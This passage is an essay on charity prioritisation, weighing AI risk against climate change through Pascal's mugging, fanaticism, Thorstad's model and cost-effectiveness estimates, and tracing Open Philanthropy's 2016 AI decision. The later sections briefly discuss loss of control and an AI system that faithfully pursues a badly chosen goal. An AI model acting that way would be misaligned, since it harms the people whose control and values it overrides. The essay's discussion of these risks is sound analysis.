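The prior is what a typical charity achieves, s is how widely charities vary around it, and e is the typical error in the estimate. Suppose a typical charity does 1 unit of good per dollar and s is also 1. A careful estimate of 5 units, with an error of 1, gives an adjusted value of 3. A speculative estimate of 100 units, with an error of 100, gives about 1.01, which is almost the same as a typical charity. The donor should therefore choose the charity with the careful estimate.

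Karnofsky reposted the piece on the forum LessWrong as a proposed solution to Pascal's mugging. In an edited email exchange (Karnofsky and Yudkowsky, 2014), he summed up his position by saying that "pretty good, seriously" beats "astronomically good, according to wild speculation".

The adjustment depends heavily on the assumption that charities' effectiveness follows a bell curve, which makes it practically impossible for a charity to be a hundred times better than average. If a few charities really are that much better, a very high estimate is more credible than the adjustment implies. The argument from neglectedness suggests that differences this large exist, so a donor who relies on that argument can't consistently use the adjustment to dismiss AI risk.

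Karnofsky did not think his objection ruled out existential risk charities. When Louie, who was raising money for the Singularity Institute, seemed to think it did, Karnofsky replied that his point was closer to the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He had already told the Institute what evidence would change his mind. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Karnofsky again rejected the idea that even a small chance of the Institute being right was enough to justify supporting it.

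When Karnofsky announced the AI priority in May 2016, he acknowledged that he had once cited Pascal's mugging as an objection to this kind of work. He still thought it was a mistake to assign a claim a probability above some level merely because people cannot reliably identify lower ones.

But he thought his forecast of at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years was different, because it came from investigation rather than guesswork. The staff had looked at the question from every angle they could think of, and several possible findings would have lowered the figure. He also believed he could tell a 10 per cent chance from a 5 per cent one. He gave meat grown from stem cells, for example, a chance of 5 per cent or less of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years. He thought bringing the AI figure below 10 per cent would take at least another six to twelve months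 of work.

GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* defends a similar distinction. It argues that when two actions have the same expected value on paper, a donor should be more hesitant about the one whose estimate rests on much shakier reasoning.

Karnofsky's reply is a good answer to the charge that he had made the 10 per cent up, but that is only one of the numbers a donor needs. It is the chance that transformative AI arrives, which says nothing about whether it leads to disaster or whether a grant would help. To get the 0.5 per cent risk in the earlier example, we could combine his 10 per cent with an invented 5 per cent chance that transformative AI ends in catastrophe:

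0.1 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000

His defence covers only the first of these three factors. On the second, he wrote that a catastrophic accident did not seem very likely overall, that the people he had consulted disagreed widely, and that he might change his mind within a year. The third is a guess about how much a grant could achieve, and nobody had a good way to check it.

Still, 1 in 200,000 is 50 billion times as large as the chance Pascal gave the mugger. Drivers wear seat belts on short trips, when the chance of a fatal crash is smaller than 1 in 200,000. Funding AI safety would resemble paying the mugger only if the second and third factors were wrong by many orders of magnitude.

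Bostrom's 2013 paper contains a better version of the reasoning that Karnofsky rejected. If an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at 1 in a million, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake may be much larger. If the chance of a mistake is 1 in 100, and the chance of the disaster given a mistake is also 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the original estimate.

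This probably strengthens the case for funding climate change more than the case for funding AI. The case against extinction from warming rests on scientific analysis, which might contain a mistake, while estimates of AI risk are mostly personal judgements that should already allow for error. But the second 1 in 100 also needs some support, because without it the figure is the kind of guess Karnofsky was right to distrust.

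### Fanaticism

Philosophers call a view fanatical if it implies that a certain benefit, however good, is always worse than a gamble with a large enough prize, however unlikely the gamble is to pay off. Maximizing expected value is fanatical if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. Most people dislike this implication, but the alternatives also have serious problems.

Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) and *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* both argue from a long series of small trades. Nick Beckstead, Karnofsky's colleague on the AI work in 2016, later wrote the second paper with Teruji Thomas.

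Imagine that you are certain to save one life, and someone offers you a 99 per cent chance of saving ten instead. That seems like a good trade. Each later offer multiplies your chance of success by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten. After 2,000 trades, you have about a 1 in 540 million chance of saving 10²⁰⁰⁰ lives. If every trade was an improvement, and a series of improvements always leaves you with something better, you should prefer this gamble to saving one person for certain.

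One way to avoid that conclusion is to refuse a trade somewhere along the way, which means letting a slightly lower chance of success outweigh any increase in the prize, however large. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that refuse a trade "timid" and theories that accept the final gamble "reckless". The other way to avoid it is to deny that a series of improvements leads to something better than the starting point. They consider all three options unpalatable. Donors who reject fanaticism therefore have to accept one of the other two, but the paradox doesn't show that they are wrong to do so.

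The simplest way to refuse is to ignore any probability below a cut-off. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000. By that standard, a donor should ignore both grants in the earlier example. But if a thousand donors each made the AI grant and the effects added up, together they would remove the whole 0.5 per cent risk, which is well above the cut-off. Each donor would have a reason to do nothing, even though all would agree that the joint project was worthwhile. Applying the cut-off to the whole project instead would require somebody to decide what counts as one project.

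Another approach is to doubt one's own calculations. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. They discuss how far this would help him avoid future muggings. The advice resembles GiveWell's 2011 adjustment, though it concerns Pascal's judgement rather than a charity's track record.

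Christian Tarsney's *Expected Value, to a Point* (2025) offers a more principled limit on following expected value. He starts from the modest rule that we should choose one option over another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. He adds that we are already very uncertain how good the world will be, for reasons unrelated to our choice. With enough of this background uncertainty, the rule requires us to follow expected value in most ordinary decisions, but it lets us decline an option whose higher expected value comes from a tiny chance of an extreme outcome.

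Tarsney's approach probably suits a funder better than a fixed cut-off, but it doesn't provide a specific threshold, because the threshold depends on the amount of background uncertainty. It also doesn't favour climate change as an existential risk. In the example, the climate grant has the smaller chance of preventing a catastrophe, so a donor who ignores very small chances should ignore that one first. The same donor could still value the 100,000 lives that the climate grant saves from hunger and heat. Rejecting fanaticism therefore makes the case for climate work more like the case for global health.

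### How long the future would last

The philosopher David Thorstad grants the use of expected value but objects to the assumed size of the future. His *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) points to a tension in the usual case for reducing existential risk. People who make that case tend to think the risk is high, but if it stays high, humanity will probably not last long, and there is much less future to save.

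In his simplest model, the chance of an existential catastrophe is r in every century, and each century that humanity survives has value v. Then:

expected value of the future = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20 per cent a century, this comes to only four centuries' worth of value. Now suppose we remove a fraction f of this century's risk. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r, and surviving it is worth v ÷ r on average, counting this century and all later ones:

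value of the reduction = f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The level of risk cancels out of the result. Even eliminating all existential risk for this century would be worth one century of human life, which is a great deal but far less than 10¹⁶ lives.

A much lower risk also drastically shortens humanity's expected future if the risk never falls. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Bostrom cites this figure as one sign that others take the risk seriously. If that rate were permanent, humanity could expect to last about another 1,000 years, a millionth of the billion years used in his most conservative estimate.

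If we apply Thorstad's model to the earlier example, with a total risk of 20 per cent a century from all causes and a steady population of 7.4 billion with one lifetime per century, the AI grant saves 185,000 lives in expectation and the climate grant saves 37,000. The AI grant still reduces existential risk five times as much, so the objection doesn't change the ranking of the two risks. But ordinary benefits are no longer negligible. If the climate grant also saved 150,000 lives by reducing hunger and heat, it would save slightly more lives than the AI grant.

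The main reply is that humanity might be passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which better institutions or technology would make existential catastrophe much less likely. If the risk fell to 0.01 per cent a century from the next century onwards, the AI grant in the example would save 370 million lives rather than 185,000. A donor who gave this only a 1 in 100 chance would still calculate an expected 3.7 million lives saved from that possibility alone.

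The usual reasons for expecting such a fall include settling other planets and societies becoming rich enough to spend more on safety. Thorstad doubts that these reasons can support a fall that is large, early and permanent. His doubts don't rule one out, but they mean that most of the grant's value may come from one optimistic scenario. A donor who is uneasy about fanaticism therefore has a reason to be uneasy about this grant too.

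Some people expect advanced AI to end the dangerous period, for instance by helping to prevent wars and engineered pandemics. If they are right, making AI go well would lower the risk in later centuries as well as this one. Work on climate change would probably not have that effect, so the size of the future would no longer cancel out of the comparison between the two causes and would favour AI. Karnofsky defended a much less ambitious claim in 2016, that transformative AI had a reasonable chance of arriving within 20 years and might go badly.

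## Measuring returns on slow problems with many causes

Effective altruists like to know what a donation achieves, which might be another reason they passed over climate change. Most climate grants are hard to assess this way. Warming does its harm over centuries, alongside poverty, war and bad government, so nobody will ever be able to name a person whose life a particular climate grant saved. AI safety grants had the same problem, since nobody in 2016 had a good way to check what one would achieve.

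The difficulty of measuring returns on climate work probably explains part of why funders preferred malaria nets. It doesn't explain well why they chose AI risk, where returns were even harder to measure.

### From a grant to a life saved

Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a group campaigning for a law that would clean up a country's power stations. To work out how many lives the grant saves, the donor has to make five estimates and multiply them together. The ranges here are invented:

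| Estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 10% | 40% |
| Grant's share of the credit | 1% | 10% |
| Carbon dioxide avoided if the law passes | 100 million tonnes | 1 billion tonnes |
| Warming caused by a trillion tonnes | 0.3°C | 0.6°C |
| Deaths per degree of warming, over all future years | 20 million | 200 million |

With the low figures, the grant avoids 0.1 × 0.01 × 100 million = 100,000 tonnes, which saves 0.6 lives. With the high figures, it avoids 40 million tonnes and saves 4,800 lives. Saving a life therefore costs between about $210 and $1.7 million. The high estimate of lives saved is 8,000 times the low one because the ranges multiply (4 × 10 × 10 × 2 × 10), even though none spans more than a factor of ten.

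That exaggerates the problem, because five separate guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each row is a 90 per cent range, the errors are independent, and they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Then the spread of the final answer is:

log₁₀(spread) = √(0.6² + 1² + 1² + 0.3² + 1²) ≈ 1.86, so the spread ≈ 72

The grant now saves between about 6 and 460 lives, at a cost of between about $2,200 and $160,000 each. The median is 54 lives, or about $19,000 each. The mean is about 125 lives, or $8,000 each, because a small chance of a very good result pulls it up. A funder who maximises expected value should use the mean. But if the donor has overestimated every step out of optimism, the errors are not independent and the true range is wider.

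The grant's share of the credit is especially hard to estimate because it depends on what would have happened without the grant. According to Gosnell in *Climate research in effective altruism*, Founders Pledge asks whether another donor would have paid anyway, whether other groups would have done roughly the same work, and whether other policies would have avoided the same emissions. If any answer is yes, the grant may have achieved almost nothing, even if the law is excellent.

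Because climate change is slow, a donor can't learn much from the result of a climate grant. In the median case, the grant prevents less than a millionth of a degree of warming, which is too little to measure. A donor who pays for malaria nets can find out within a few years whether people are sleeping under them, and can rely on trials that compared deaths in places with and without nets.

A donor choosing between two climate groups only has to compare the tonnes, because the warming per tonne and the deaths per degree are roughly the same for both. The whole calculation is necessary only when comparing climate change with another cause, which is what Open Philanthropy was trying to do.

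### The evidence from 2013

In its May 2013 climate review, Open Philanthropy said it was "not confident in our assessment of the likely returns" to any of the climate strategies it listed. This is the best evidence that measurement problems counted against climate change.

But this evidence is weaker than it seems, since the staff may have lacked confidence mainly because they hadn't looked very hard. They had not yet studied what earlier climate philanthropy had achieved, though they planned to. GiveWell also warned that it usually spent a fixed amount of time on such reviews and vetted them less thoroughly than its charity recommendations. The staff never wrote that the returns were impossible to estimate.

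After a closer look at geoengineering research in October 2013, the funders were still "a fair distance from having a confident view" of its value to a philanthropist, according to a post on Coefficient Giving's website. They nonetheless ranked it level with AI in March 2015 and funded it that summer.

A month after the geoengineering post, the staff asked whether donors who try to change policy get good value. GiveWell's *The track record of policy-oriented philanthropy* (2013) concluded that reaching a reasonable answer could take enormous effort over many years. The most impressive claimed successes were generally the hardest to evaluate. For example, advocates of American health care reform had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over decades before Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010, and it was hard to tell which of that spending had helped.

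The post gives the example of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which started a campaign against smoking in 1991 and eventually spent about $700 million on research, new organisations and indirect support for lobbying in the states. The campaign showed little sign of progress for about the first five years. In its own evaluation, the foundation later estimated that there were between 5.3 and 14.2 million fewer smokers. If the true figure was 10 million, the campaign cost about $70 for each person who stopped or never started.

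A cost of $70 per person would compare well with GiveWell's top charity, which then gained a year of life for about $80, since smoking can take several years off a life. But GiveWell had not checked the foundation's figures, and the result depends heavily on how much credit the foundation deserves. If it deserved only a tenth, the cost would be $700 per person.

A reader of the post, Aaron Dorfman, said his organisation had already studied 400 policy wins over three years and found a return of $115 for every dollar. GiveWell thought the study looked useful but wanted more evidence that the nonprofits had caused the wins.

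By the end of 2013, the staff knew that policy work was hard to measure and expected that useful estimates of its good per dollar could take a long time. They decided to look for policy grants anyway, partly because they had a rough impression that it took less money to become a significant player in policy than in direct aid or scientific research. Open Philanthropy later made criminal justice reform a priority, although a change in sentencing law also has many causes. If poor measurement had been enough to rule out a cause, it should have ruled out criminal justice reform as well as climate change.

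### AI risk was harder to measure

To estimate the return on a grant for AI safety research, a donor would need to know how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, whether the research will find a way to prevent one, whether AI developers will use that method, and whether someone else would have found it in time anyway.

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe published after Open Philanthropy's decision differ by a factor of about 130, partly because they measure slightly different things. The spread is still wider than the factor of 72 for the whole climate calculation, and the donor also has to estimate what effect the research will have.

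Climate donors also have a useful intermediate measure, the tonne of carbon dioxide. If a law closes a coal plant, engineers can work out how much the plant would have emitted, long before anyone knows what harm those emissions would have done. AI safety had no comparable measure in 2016, and nobody could calculate how much a research paper reduced risk.

A donor who ranked these causes by how measurable their results were would therefore have put malaria nets first, climate change well below them and AI risk last. Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority, so it can't have used this ranking.

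### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky had once held a similar view. He described giving it up in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (Karnofsky 2016), which he wrote some months after announcing the AI priority.

When Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell in 2007, he thought that anyone's reasoning was very unreliable by itself. He believed people got better results through a "feedback loop" of trying something, seeing how it went, adjusting it and trying again. He thought most nonprofits had poor feedback loops, and he hoped that GiveWell's emphasis on measurement would improve them. He considered AI risk "a particularly strong example" of the problem because the people worried about it seemed to rely on argument alone, without much contact with experts or the wider world.

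The history of philanthropy helped change his mind. His staff had looked through 100 claimed successes, and in many of them donors had pursued an ambitious goal with little feedback and roughly achieved it. He also read more widely and found that research institutions such as Bell Labs had produced great value with little competition or accountability. Some thinkers had been right long before there was much evidence for their views. His favourite example was Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who argued for equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery.

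He had also learned at GiveWell that measuring what nonprofits achieve was far harder than he had expected. By his old reasoning, this should have made him more pessimistic about them, but when he visited charities he found fewer problems than he had feared. He came to accept more informal signs of progress, such as whether a group could hire people with strong records or get the attention of important figures.

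This evidence is fairly thin. People remember Bentham partly because he turned out to be right, and many confident reasoners who were wrong have been forgotten. Karnofsky considered this objection but doubted that it explained everything, because he had found several big successes among only a few of the largest foundations. He acknowledged that he had not kept good records of his reading. A group can also hire impressive people and win attention without affecting the problem it works on.

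He still thought feedback was powerful, that donors should be more careful without it, and that many effective altruists gave it too little weight. For people with little time to think about their giving, he considered it "highly defensible" to support GiveWell's top charities instead of more speculative work.

Karnofsky wrote that this change had made him "less resistant" to the arguments for working on AI risk. That change doesn't explain why he preferred AI to climate change, because a funder who stops insisting on measurable results should become more open to climate policy too. He also gave more weight to a change in how he interpreted the lack of concern among AI experts.

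### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky had already made much of this the organisation's policy. *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016) was published on 4 April, a month before the case for prioritising AI. It argues that a few enormous successes may account for much of the good that philanthropy does. A funder who believes this should support many projects that will probably fail.

Open Philanthropy judged grants by their expected value, so it was willing to fund work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail if the possible benefit was large enough. Moskovitz and Tuna accepted the same principle for their own money. Good Ventures describes them as "risk-neutral" between safe bets, such as giving cash to very poor people, and speculative work on dangerous technologies.

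The post gives historical examples of philanthropic successes so large that one could make up for many failures. Its main example is the Rockefeller Foundation's research on farming in poor countries, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and so saving over a billion people from starvation. It also mentions Katharine McCormick, who paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill when other funders would not.

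This approach makes it hard for a funder to learn whether it is choosing well. If a funder makes ten grants, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, there is a 35 per cent chance that all ten fail (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Ten failures are therefore only weak evidence of bad judgement. With fifty such grants, the chance that all fail drops to about 0.5 per cent.

The returns on AI safety grants are harder to measure than those on the contraceptive pill, because people could see that the pill worked. If a grant helps prevent a catastrophe, the funder may never find out whether the catastrophe would have happened without it. The same applies to climate grants that aim to prevent the most extreme warming.

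The policy could still favour AI in one respect. Karnofsky argued that good evidence usually takes a long and well-funded effort to produce, so a funder who demands it will mostly back ideas that others have already explored rather than neglected ones. Under the policy, the lack of evidence about AI risk was no longer a reason to reject it, but most climate work could still be rejected because it already had much more money.

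In December 2016, Open Philanthropy explained that it was usually unsure how to weigh a grant in one cause against a grant in another, and that when it was unsure, it often gave substantially to both. Uncertainty about whether climate change was a better cause than AI would therefore have been a reason to fund both, so the staff must have had some other reason to leave out most climate work.

The argument for hits-based giving also lacked a success rate. The same month, in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to find one and offered $1,500 to have it done.

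Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, later restated the policy more cautiously in *Hits-Based Giving*. It says that its models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which can be a practical reason to choose the safer of two grants. It also says it won't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. It lists protein research that helped win a Nobel Prize among its successes, but it admits to disappointments too. After COVID-19, it funded campaigns for stronger pandemic preparedness, but Congress never authorised most of the money they asked for.

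### Malaria nets

Measurability is a better explanation for why many effective altruists gave to malaria charities instead of climate charities. GiveWell's readers came to it because they wanted evidence, and until 2011 it looked for charities that were "proven, cost-effective, scalable". Very little climate work could pass the first test.

Measurability is only part of the explanation. Giving What We Can estimated what climate giving could achieve, and its early 2016 figure for Cool Earth was about $6,700 for a year of healthy life. GiveWell's 2013 figure for its top charity was about $80 for a year of life. The two organisations used different methods and the estimates are a few years apart, but the Cool Earth figure is about 84 times as high. A donor who took both numbers at face value would still have chosen the health charity.

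Uncertainty gave donors another reason to choose measurable charities. Karnofsky argued in 2011 that a shaky estimate should barely change a donor's view of a charity, so an estimate of very high returns from a climate charity would have needed strong evidence before a donor preferred it to malaria nets. Most individual donors had neither the time to gather that evidence nor enough money to spread over fifty risky projects. Karnofsky still recommended measurable charities for donors in this position.

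### Founders Pledge's estimates

Founders Pledge included the Coalition for Rainforest Nations in its first climate recommendations, published in 2018, two years after Open Philanthropy chose AI. According to Gosnell, Founders Pledge later dropped the group because its estimate of the group's cost-effectiveness had fallen by two orders of magnitude. A revision that large would raise the estimated cost of avoiding a tonne of emissions from, for example, 10 cents to $10.

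Founders Pledge has since concluded that adding up costs and benefits can't by itself show that a climate grant is excellent, because the calculation has too many uncertain steps where analysts could choose different numbers. It puts more effort into comparing possible grants by asking the same questions about each. This makes sense for a fund that gives only to climate work, since many of the uncertainties cancel out, but it doesn't help a donor who wants to compare climate change with malaria.

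Its climate fund also aims to reduce damage, so it doesn't count every tonne of emissions equally. If damage rises with the square of warming, avoiding a tonne does about twice as much good in a world heading for 4°C as in one heading for 2°C. The fund therefore looks for technologies, such as advanced nuclear power, that would still help if the popular solutions failed. Reducing damage may be the better goal, but it adds another uncertain step, because the donor has to guess which future the grant will matter in.

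People still gave despite this. Gosnell's best guess was that Founders Pledge and Giving Green, another organisation that recommends climate charities, had together influenced $50–100 million in donations by late 2023.

### Rethink Priorities' model

The most detailed comparison with health charities appeared ten years after Open Philanthropy's decision. Rethink Priorities' *Can Climate Change Be More Cost-Effective than the Best GHD Interventions?* (2026) compares giving to funds such as those of Founders Pledge and Giving Green with the best giving in global health and development (GHD). It does not consider AI.

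Rethink Priorities, an effective altruist research organisation, assumed that these funds avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide for between $0.50 and $3.50. Counting only deaths from heat and fossil-fuel air pollution, it estimated a median cost of about $10,000 per life saved. The best opportunities in global health could save a young child's life for about $2,550 and an adult's for $1,600, so climate giving was four to six times as expensive. Climate projects with more certain results, such as paying for carbon capture, were orders of magnitude worse.

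Deaths are only part of the harm, so Rethink Priorities also calculated a broader return:

return = harm avoided per tonne ÷ cost of avoiding a tonne

The social cost of carbon is the harm, in money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Rethink Priorities started from a model that puts it at $195, including deaths from heat, rising seas, energy bills and damage to farming. It then added air pollution, valued every life equally regardless of where or when the person lived, and gave more weight to a dollar lost by a poor person than by a rich one. These changes raised the estimate to about $1,600 a tonne. At a median cost of about $2 to prevent a tonne of emissions, each dollar given does about $800 worth of good.

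The lowest return Coefficient Giving would then accept on a global health grant was $2,000 per dollar. Climate giving fell well short until Rethink Priorities counted two kinds of harm that the original model leaves out.

Two effects could raise estimates of the harm from climate change. One is tipping points, such as thawing permafrost that releases more greenhouse gases and causes further thawing. These add about 25 per cent to the estimated harm. The other is slower economic growth. In the standard models, a drought makes a country poorer for a while, and its economy then grows as fast as before. If warming instead permanently reduced yearly growth from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent, the economy would be about 9 per cent smaller after a century. Rethink Priorities multiplied the harm by 2 for a cautious estimate of this effect and by 5 for a fairly high one.

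| Harm counted | Return per dollar | Return if the harm per tonne is five times too high |
|---|---|---|
| Health, seas, energy and farming | $800 | $160 |
| Also tipping points | $1,000 | $200 |
| Also slower growth, cautious estimate | $2,000 | $400 |
| Also slower growth, fairly high estimate | $5,000 | $1,000 |

Climate giving reached the $2,000 bar only when the model counted both tipping points and slower growth. Stein (2026) reported in *New Research* in August that Coefficient Giving has since cut the bar to $1,000 because it expects more donations in future, presumably from employees of AI companies. Counting tipping points alone is enough to make climate giving competitive at the new bar. Stein disclosed that he runs Giving Green and sits on Rethink Priorities' board.

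The last column of the table shows the results if Johannes Ackva, who manages Founders Pledge's climate fund, is right. In a reply to Stein, he argued that the model behind the $195 assumes implausibly high emissions in the 22nd century, and that this alone probably makes the harm per tonne at least five times too high. His criticism deserves attention because a higher figure would benefit his own fund, though he had spent only about five minutes looking at the underlying paper. Applying his correction to the whole $1,600 is also too harsh, since part of that figure comes from air pollution, which kills people much sooner.

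Stein replied that a more optimistic emissions scenario lowered the usual estimate by only 15 per cent, from $185 to $158. But the calculator he used gives little weight to harm after 2100, which is the harm in dispute. Neither had rerun Rethink Priorities' version, so the size of the error remains unknown. Abbie Clare, who worked on the model, defended its starting figure as a middle ground between published estimates of about $66 and more than $1,000 a tonne, a roughly fifteenfold range for a single step in the calculation.

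Others objected that the comparison was lopsided. If it counts the growth lost to warming, it should also count the growth gained from health programmes, because healthy children learn more and earn more as adults. Tom Vargas, Clare's co-author, agreed that they had examined growth mostly on the climate side. He said that in a quick reading of the research he had found no strong evidence on whether health programmes speed up or slow growth. That makes the size of the effect uncertain, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that it is zero.

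The cost of avoiding a tonne is just as uncertain. Another critic, Matthew Dahlhausen, said the evidence that climate funds avoid emissions for $1–2 a tonne was weak, since the figure comes from poorly tested models of what grants might do. Stein admitted that his organisation's modelling was very uncertain, because most of the groups it supports affect emissions through long chains of policy and technology.

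According to Stein, Coefficient Giving recently made its own estimate of about $700 of harm per tonne, which excluded harm after roughly 2100 and, as far as he knew, effects on growth. He had heard about it from staff and had not seen the analysis. If averting a tonne cost $1, climate giving would return $700 per dollar, not far below the new bar. At Rethink Priorities' median cost of $2 a tonne, it would return $350.

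## Why AI risk seemed workable by 2016

For years, Karnofsky's main doubt about AI risk was whether work on it could succeed. He considered the cause important and neglected, but thought that trying to make a technology safe decades before anyone built it could easily be futile. Even in its May 2016 case for prioritising AI, Open Philanthropy called the cause's tractability only "reasonable", rating it lower than importance or neglectedness.

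By 2016, Karnofsky had changed his mind about why so few experts were worried about AI risk and how soon powerful AI might arrive. He had also come across technical problems that researchers could start on at once. This was enough to move AI up the list of priorities, though nobody had solved a major safety problem since 2014.

### Why so few experts were worried

Karnofsky first heard the argument about AI risk in 2007. He accepted that a very powerful AI system would not necessarily share human values. But hardly any AI researchers endorsed MIRI's work, and he assumed they knew of a strong objection and hadn't bothered to explain it.

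By 2012 Karnofsky had guessed at an objection to MIRI's argument, which was that engineers might naturally build AI "tools" rather than "agents". A tool works like a route planner, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person, while an agent acts on its own conclusions. If engineers built tools, people would stay in charge and much of MIRI's worry would disappear.

He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting people who worked on AI. As he recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, their colleagues mostly took no interest in the risks, or avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious. They didn't seem to have specific reasons for dismissing the risks. In his June 2014 note on Berger's shortlist, he asked whether researchers had "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or were neglecting something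 useful. He guessed that they were neglecting something useful, while Berger was inclined to defer to them.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out soon afterwards. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication, thought its message was much like MIRI's, only clearer, and would have confidently predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it got a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that giving AI systems the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none of the AI researchers he read used his argument about tools. Friends in the field gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

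This is decent evidence, though not proof, that researchers had no decisive objection. Researchers who had one might not have written it up, because people rarely spend weeks carefully rebutting an idea they find far-fetched. Many of the critics discussed conscious machines with hostile feelings, whereas Bostrom worried about a system that faithfully pursues a badly chosen goal. Their failure to address his argument doesn't show that it had no good rebuttal.

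### The conference and the open letter

Open Philanthropy paused its investigation when it learned that the Future of Life Institute was planning an AI conference in Puerto Rico for January 2015. Howie Lempel attended for Open Philanthropy with Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science doctoral student who advised the staff.

After the conference, the institute published an open letter calling for research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial". The signatories included Stuart Russell and the founders of the AI company DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known researchers in the field. In March, Open Philanthropy called the conference a "major update" and took the letter as fairly clear evidence that a wide range of experts saw real risks and thought useful research could begin.

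The letter was vague about which risks it meant. A linked document mentioned loss of control among many other issues. Karnofsky did not read the letter as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, but he thought the conference had disproved his earlier guess that a strong hidden objection existed.

In its August 2015 report, Open Philanthropy made an odder argument about the signatures. If the signatories meant to support research on loss of control, that was a reason to take the problem seriously. If they didn't, the people best placed to study the problem had signed without examining it, which was also a reason for concern. An observation that supports the same conclusion under either reading is usually weak evidence. The signatures do make it less likely that these researchers had thought hard about loss of control and knew why it was nonsense, since in that case some of them would probably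 have said so.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, concluded that no established field had real expertise on the risks from AI. These risks mix technical and social questions, and no branch of computer science has an obvious reason to study them. If he was right, the lack of expert support that had put him off in 2012 had never been much of a reason for doubt. But his conclusion also removed a check on his judgement, because it left nobody to defer to except people already worried about AI.

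### Whether Musk had left anything to fund

Elon Musk attended the conference and gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million within days. In a statement reprinted in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he said that leading researchers considered AI safety important and that he agreed. Most of the money was for technical research, according to CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded and Musk advised.

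Karnofsky now worried instead that the events that had convinced him might have convinced everyone else too, and that AI would no longer be neglected. Musk's gift was nearly six times what AI Impacts later estimated the whole field had spent in 2014.

Musk's terms spread the first round's $6 million evenly over three years, so the gift was less overwhelming than it looked. An extra $2 million a year would still more than double 2014 spending, but it was a small fraction of what applicants had asked for.

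Lempel and Dario Amodei read the first-round proposals. They found fewer very strong ones than the institute had led them to expect, but still more good ones than $6 million would cover. Good Ventures added its $1,186,000 in response. Open Philanthropy reported this was enough to fund all the proposals the expert panel considered strongest, 37 projects in total.

Musk's donation left some work to fund, but not much. If about $1.2 million covered the rest of the best proposals, the field could not have put tens of millions to good use that year, because it lacked researchers more than money.

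Open Philanthropy then hired Daniel Dewey as a contractor to survey the field. In 2016 it reported that few people at the organisations working on AI risk had much experience of mainstream AI research, and that academics had little career incentive to take up the subject. A patient funder could try to change that. Musk, meanwhile, had turned to OpenAI. Karnofsky still had reservations, including that the well-funded AI companies might end up doing all the useful safety work themselves.

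### What deep learning changed

Deep learning means training large artificial neural networks on examples instead of writing rules for a computer to follow. In the years before 2016, it produced rapid progress on several problems that had little in common:

- **Recognising images:** in a well-known annual contest, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.6 per cent in 2015. A trained person got 5.1 per cent wrong.
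- **Transcribing speech:** the error rate on a standard set of recordings fell from about 24 per cent with an older method in 2011 to about 8 per cent with deep learning in 2015.
- **Playing Go:** in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in four games out of five.

Karnofsky took these results from Dewey's list of advances that had impressed or surprised AI researchers. Dewey thought AlphaGo's place on the list was debatable, given how much money and computing power had gone into it.

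The results mattered to Karnofsky because one general method had produced them all. Many people he spoke to assumed that each human skill would need its own specialised breakthrough, which would put transformative AI a long way off. Deep learning raised the possibility that a few general methods would be enough.

Reinforcement learning damaged Karnofsky's argument that AI could be built as a tool rather than an agent. It produces agents, because the system tries different actions and learns which ones earn a reward. Karnofsky had also expected engineers to be able to inspect an AI system's reasoning, but people found it very hard to see how a trained network reached its answers.

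### Twenty-five conversations

In early 2016 the staff asked 35 AI researchers they didn't know well to discuss their plans, and tried especially hard to find critics. By May they had held 25 conversations. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies, and the rest were with students and junior researchers.

Open Philanthropy met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected. Most of the researchers it spoke to seemed broadly supportive, but most had also spent little time on the subject. A couple were highly sceptical, and a few prominent people who might also have been sceptical declined to talk.

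These conversations made the staff only slightly more positive, which seems about right, because a busy researcher who hears a polite stranger's plans for an hour may well call them reasonable. The conversations did make it less likely that most of the field thought the project was foolish. That mattered for tractability because Open Philanthropy needed mainstream researchers to do the work.

### Problems that researchers could start on

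Karnofsky had long given weight to the argument that early technical research would be useless because AI methods would change so much before anyone built transformative AI. The best answer was a list of problems that already made sense for existing methods.

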